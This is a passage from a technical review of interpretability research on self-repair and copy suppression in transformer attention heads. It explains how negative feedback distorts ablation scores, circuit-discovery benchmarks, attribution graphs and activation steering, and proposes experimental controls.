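The dose axis may also miss a response that an ablation triggers. At every dose, the name movers still write the part of their output that is common to both prompts, such as the information that the next word is a name. Zero ablation also removes this shared part. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads depend mainly on something other than the direction of the predicted name. If that something is in the shared part, the backup heads would stay inactive at every dose and respond only to an ablation. The near-zero slopes of L10H1 and L10H6, both backup heads, are consistent with this.

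A dose fully describes any ablation of a neuron, because a neuron's activation is one number and any replacement lies somewhere on the axis. It can describe an ablation of a head only partly. A head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, so a replacement can differ from both clean outputs in ways that the dose does not measure.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results would not describe a component that has a slope near zero in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They also accept that they have not ruled out such components. A standing coupling explains L10H7 well and at least part of the response of several backup heads. Evidence from one circuit and one true-or-false task is not enough to show that self-repair always comes from a standing coupling.

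### Controls for disturbance

Graded doses show how a later head's response grows, but not whether the head is responding to the writer's content. A larger change to the writer is also a larger disturbance, so a head that reacts to any damage could show a gradual response too. For example, when Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, copy suppression fell towards zero. Each removal took away more of the signal for the right name, but it also moved the model further from its normal state.

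**Strengthening and reversing the writer.** Doses of +0.5 and +1.5 are equally far from the clean run, but the first weakens the writer's signal and the second strengthens it. A suppressor should oppose the right answer less at +0.5 and more at +1.5, whereas a general response to damage should change in the same direction at both doses. Ahmad and colleagues tested reversal thoroughly but used no dose above +1, so nobody has made this comparison for their counterweights.

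Other experiments have strengthened the writing head's signal. McDougall and colleagues added copies of L9H9's output to the queries of L10H7 and L11H10, which made both heads attend more to the right name, but they measured only attention. Patrawala and colleagues tested both weaker and stronger signals for whole layers. The next layer's opposition fell when the signal was weaker and rose when it was stronger, as feedback predicts.

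An experimenter can replace the name movers' output on the prompt about Mary and John with their output on a different sentence whose right answer is also "Mary". This disturbs the model realistically but keeps the name, so L10H7's contribution should stay close to its clean value. If the other sentence's answer is "Peter" instead, L10H7 should oppose "Mary" less. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the name itself.

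McDougall and colleagues ran the half of this test that uses unrelated names, but the half that uses the same name is still a proposal. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models pick up rules from examples, uses a similar control. Its donor prompts follow the same rule with different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from information that does not depend on the tokens.

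A control for disturbance keeps the writer's output and adds a random vector with the same norm as the change the ablation makes. A suppressor should hardly respond to this, while a head that reacts to damage should respond about as much as it does to the ablation. Replacing the writer's output with noise is a worse control because it removes the signal as well as disturbing the model.

The choice of noise affects how demanding this control is. A random vector in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically has about 1/√768, or 4%, of its length along any given direction, so it would barely affect the directions that L10H7's query reads, and the head would pass too easily. Random combinations of the 64 directions the writer can write in would be a harder test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) injected random activations as a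 control on 32 arithmetic word problems and concluded that arbitrary disturbance alone did not explain its results. That study did not examine self-repair, and for a writer and its suppressor the control is still only a proposal. The closest completed test is by Gong and colleagues, whose matched sets of random heads did not make the same backup heads important.

**Heads that the intervention cannot reach.** A head in the writers' own layer or an earlier one cannot respond to them, so a reliable slope there would point to a measurement error. Ahmad and colleagues checked twelve such heads in GPT-2 small. None had a reliable slope, and six did not change at all. This result is slightly fragile, because L8H10's slope counts as reliable if the fit leaves out the clean run.

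The same check on sixteen components in Qwen and Mistral showed that $E$ can change even when a component has not responded. Neuron 9609 in layer 22 of Qwen is in the same layer as the first of the two writers, so its activation could not change. Its contribution on true statements still rose from 0.29 to 0.39 at full reversal, because later components used its unchanged output differently. Recording a component's own activation, or a head's attention pattern, would show whether it had responded.

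Unreachable heads also cannot rule out a response to damage, because a disturbance travels forward through the layers just as a signal does. Ruling it out requires later heads that the disturbance can reach but that have no role in the task. In a related control, Gupta and colleagues held heads that had hardly responded at their clean outputs, as they did with the responding heads, to check whether overwriting a head was harmful in itself. Running the full range of doses on such heads, and comparing their slopes with L10H7's, would show how much of a typical slope comes from disturbance alone.

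## What suppression does to importance scores, circuit maps and steering

Many studies rank heads by how far the model's output falls when the experimenter ablates each one in turn. If a suppressor with gain $g$ opposes a writer and nothing else responds, closed-loop ablation gives the writer a score of

$$\text{ablation score} = (1-g) \times \text{direct effect}$$

The score correctly predicts what the model loses without the writer, but it understates what the writer contributes. It can also reverse the order of two heads that face different gains, as in this invented example:

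| Head | Direct effect | Gain it faces | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |

If later heads suppressed both writers with the same gain, the writers' scores would shrink but keep their order. Equal gains are unlikely in GPT-2 small, because both L10H7 and L11H10 can suppress L9H9, but only L11H10 can suppress L10H0. Other things being equal, ablation should therefore favour writers in later layers. If the total gain on a writer is above 1, its score becomes negative, so a head that supports the right answer looks harmful.

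### Interaction effects in the name task

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on the task with Mary and John. They compared two ways of patching a head $M$ between a normal prompt $a$ and a second prompt $a'$. The usual method runs the model on $a$ and replaces the head's output with its output on $a'$. The drop in the logit difference $Y$ is the *natural indirect effect* (NIE). The opposite method runs the model on $a'$ and inserts the head's output from $a$, and the rise is the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

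$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \qquad\qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

INT is the head's interaction with the rest of the model. It has the same form as the four-point contrast, with everything that bypasses the head in place of a single later head.

The experiment ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair had the same sentence template as the first but new names, none of them repeated. The ranks below order all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

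| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

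The usual score ranks L10H0 above L9H9 and makes L9H6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. Copy suppression probably explains part of this. The second prompt does not contain "Mary", so when the experimenter inserts L9H9's output there, L10H7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and the signal is barely suppressed. On the normal prompt, patching L9H9 also reduces the suppression.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the name movers' negative interactions as backup compensation, but their results suggest that L10H7 is a larger cause. When they ablated the three name movers, L10H7's score rose by 1.52, from −1.25 to 0.27. This kind of dependence is symmetric, so the name movers' joint score would also be 1.52 higher if L10H7 were ablated first. The corresponding changes for the eight backup heads add up to about 1.06. This comparison is approximate because adding the changes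 ignores dependence among the backup heads.

The bias also affects heads further upstream. L8H6 helps the name movers find "Mary", which also gives L10H7 more to suppress. Based on the interaction between the two heads, L8H6's score would be about 1.84 without L10H7, instead of 1.21.

Ranking by PIE avoids some of these errors but introduces others. The second prompt has no repeated name for the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads to signal. NIE ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, whereas PIE ranks only L5H5 there. The intact model does depend on these heads, but NIE overstates their effect if it is read as a measure of what they do on their own.

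The disagreement also varies with the choice of prompts. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.996. For the name task, the correlation is 0.919 when the second prompt only swaps the names and 0.509 when it uses new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names falls to 0.15.

As with the four-point contrast, suppression can be present even when the interaction is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that INT is zero when everything downstream of the head responds linearly. With a linear suppressor, NIE and PIE both equal $(1-g)$ times the change in the writer's signal, so they match but both understate the writer's effect. The clean-up heads in gelu-4l respond almost linearly, so they could cause this bias without a large INT to reveal it.

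### Scores that hold later heads fixed

One remedy is to score heads in open loop. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) do this in *Slaying the Hydra* by patching a set of heads while pinning some later heads at their clean values, then averaging over many choices of both. Without pinning, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. They attribute the change to the backups no longer being able to take over, but pinning also keeps L10H7 from reducing its suppression, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

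Pinning does not always help. Pinning every eligible later head during circuit search made the circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B by all three measures. On Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits became more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. One likely reason is that pinning also blocks legitimate effects, such as L8H6's influence on where the name movers attend. The evaluation also let all unpatched heads recompute, which may favour rankings made under the same condition.

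Suppression also causes a problem for fast methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. If a writer's direct effect is 1.0 and the response of later components is −0.9, a 10% error in either estimate is about as large as the true total of 0.1. *AtP* (2024) reports that such cancellation causes components to be missed, and proposes GradDrop, a change to the gradient calculation, to reduce the problem. Two of the components that GradDrop recovered best had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. If a single linear suppressor caused the difference, its gain would be 0.81 and 0.92 respectively, but any opposing downstream response of the same size would give the same ratios.

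A low ablation score can also arise within a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same content. Removing either position from the attention shifts its share to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged. The output changes only when both are removed. Neither position suppresses the other, so a low ablation score is not evidence of negative feedback.

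### Suppressors in circuit maps

A *circuit* is a subset of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually test its *faithfulness* by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the full model's logit difference remains. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that some studies use this measure to look for components that help with the task, while others look for any component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The benchmark therefore has two scores, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. CPR rewards high faithfulness without an upper limit, while CMD measures the distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

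The example from the section on open-loop ablation shows how the two scores treat a suppressor. The writer contributes 3.0, the suppressor −1.5 and everything else 2.0, and an empty circuit gives zero.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Writer and suppressor | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Writer and everything else | 5.0 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
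| All components | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

Leaving the suppressor out improves CPR at every circuit size. CMD penalises a large circuit that omits the suppressor, but also a small circuit that includes it before enough supporting components are present. So even a score that counts harmful components can penalise a method for finding a suppressor early.

This overshoot occurs in practice. *Slaying the Hydra* compares its circuits with those of a method called MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. The paper's totals for 1 − CMD over the twelve cases were 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for its own method. The researchers did not check whether the components missing from MAttr's circuits were suppressors. Their preferred summary score caps faithfulness at 1, so it does not penalise leaving out suppressors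 either.

Suppressors can also make the result of a circuit search depend on the order in which it removes connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a method that removes connections one at a time. The results were unstable when the goal was to keep the remaining circuit's performance close to the full model's. Once the circuit scored above the full model, the search discarded components that it would otherwise have kept. For example, if the search removes L10H7 first, it may then remove a name mover to bring the score back down. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on the name task, no single combination of search method and metric recovers the full known circuit.

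A map that labels each component as helpful or harmful may be wrong even if it is complete. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 118 heads outside the published name circuit, the logit difference fell by 1.44 if the circuit was intact but rose by 1.08 if the circuit had already been removed.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An *attribution graph* maps a single forward pass in more detail. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often have a recognisable meaning, and its edges give the influence of one feature on another. Anthropic's original graphs held attention patterns fixed so that these influences would be linear. An edge in such a graph can show that a head like L10H7 carries "Mary" forward and lowers the logit for "Mary", but not that the name movers caused the head to attend to "Mary". The graph would therefore predict the result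 of an ablation with frozen attention patterns, but not that of an ordinary ablation, where the patterns can change.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing information. They break down a head's attention score as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7, but into pairs of features instead of contributions from whole components:

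$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j q_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, k_j$$

Here $q_i$ are the features at the attending position and $k_j$ are the features at the attended position. The sums also include bias and error terms. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention. A second quantity, the *head loading*, gives each head's share of an edge in the graph.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph showed only that information came from the earlier "Sally". The new terms show that the responsible heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from what these heads match against made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

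In this analysis, copy suppression should appear as a positive attention term between a predicted "Mary" and the earlier "Mary", together with a negative head loading on the logit of "Mary". A search for negative attention terms would miss it, because those terms reduce attention, whereas a copy suppressor attends more to the token it suppresses. Kamath and colleagues do not report such a case and have no automatic way to find important inhibitory effects. Their terms explain attention scores, but not the competition between positions that follows in the softmax.

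Their intervention on "Sally" required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to positions they had not attended to before. A suppressor that attends less would also weaken the intervention, so this result shows that other heads respond through attention but does not identify the kind of response.

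### Interfering heads

*Causal head gating*, a method from Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), sorts heads by their effect on a task. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and fits all the gates together to improve the model's predictions. Two versions of the fit add a small pressure, one towards open gates and the other towards closed gates. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open in both versions, *interfering* if it stays closed in both, and *irrelevant* if it follows the pressure.

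The researchers applied the method to four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task, with ten random seeds each. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but at most 1.3% did in all ten. The role of most heads therefore seems to depend on which other heads are active.

An "interfering" label shows that a head's output makes the correct text less likely when the other gates have their fitted values, but it does not establish feedback. The head could be promoting a wrong answer, or lowering the right one regardless of what earlier heads write. A true suppressor could also receive any of the three labels. L10H7 harms the name task but slightly improves predictions on ordinary text, and the head would have little left to oppose if the fit closed its writers' gates. Nam and colleagues say that the method does not reveal why heads matter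 or what they compute. A test for feedback could fix a writer's gate at several values and measure whether the interfering head's output changes with the gate.

### Resistance to steering

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which effective steering needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. They suggest that the next layer may cancel part of the added vector, so steering works only when the vector is larger than the layer can correct for.

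If a correction removes a fixed fraction $g$ of a steering vector, the vector must be $1/(1-g)$ times as strong to have the same effect. It must be about 1.7 times as strong when $g = 0.4$ and ten times as strong when $g = 0.9$. A correction with limited capacity would instead produce a threshold. For example, if a layer removes 90% of a vector but never more than 9 units, a vector of strength 10 leaves 1 unit and a vector of strength 20 leaves 11.

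Patrawala and colleagues support the idea with evidence that layer-to-layer correction weakens when the earlier layer's output is greatly amplified, but they did not run a steering experiment. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, which would be a useful test.

The need for large steering vectors is well documented, but its cause is not. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and tried to restore the correct task by steering. For reference, they replaced the last token's state at the steering layer and every later layer with its value from a prompt with correct answers.

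| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Size of steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 | 26 |
| Effect, as a share of the reference | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of the same vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of the correct prompt's state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

In Qwen, a vector 77 times as large had about 78 times the effect, which gives little sign of a threshold. In Llama, a vector 26 times as large had about 48 times the effect, which is more than proportional. Two strengths per model are too few to determine the shape of the response, and the effects at natural size are close to zero.

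In the last row, even inserting the state from the correct prompt at one layer did almost nothing. This suggests an explanation other than cancellation. Later layers can still read the shuffled examples at earlier positions, and may recompute the original answer. In a further test, subtracting the steering vector a few layers after it was added removed its effect, so the model had not converted it into a lasting representation of the task by then. This test does not show how much of the vector later layers had cancelled.

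Suppression through attention does not seem to be the main obstacle to steering, at least for a model's tendency to refuse requests. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores during steering, which would stop a head like L10H7 from responding. If such heads strongly counteracted the steering vector, freezing the scores should have improved steering, but it made steering 8.83% worse on average across three model families. Attention changes that help steering could have masked some of the counteraction, and MLPs could still respond to the vector.

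Resistance to steering can also develop as a model generates text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that drift off topic under steering and then correct themselves. Features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers that were correct from the start. The model can attend to its earlier tokens, so the correction does not require one layer to cancel another's output within a forward pass.

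An open-loop experiment would test the cancellation proposal directly. The experimenter would add the vector while holding the next layer's output at its value from the unsteered run, then find the smallest vector that changes the answer. The result would support cancellation if this vector were much smaller than the one ordinary steering requires, and if holding an unrelated layer fixed did not reduce the required size as much.
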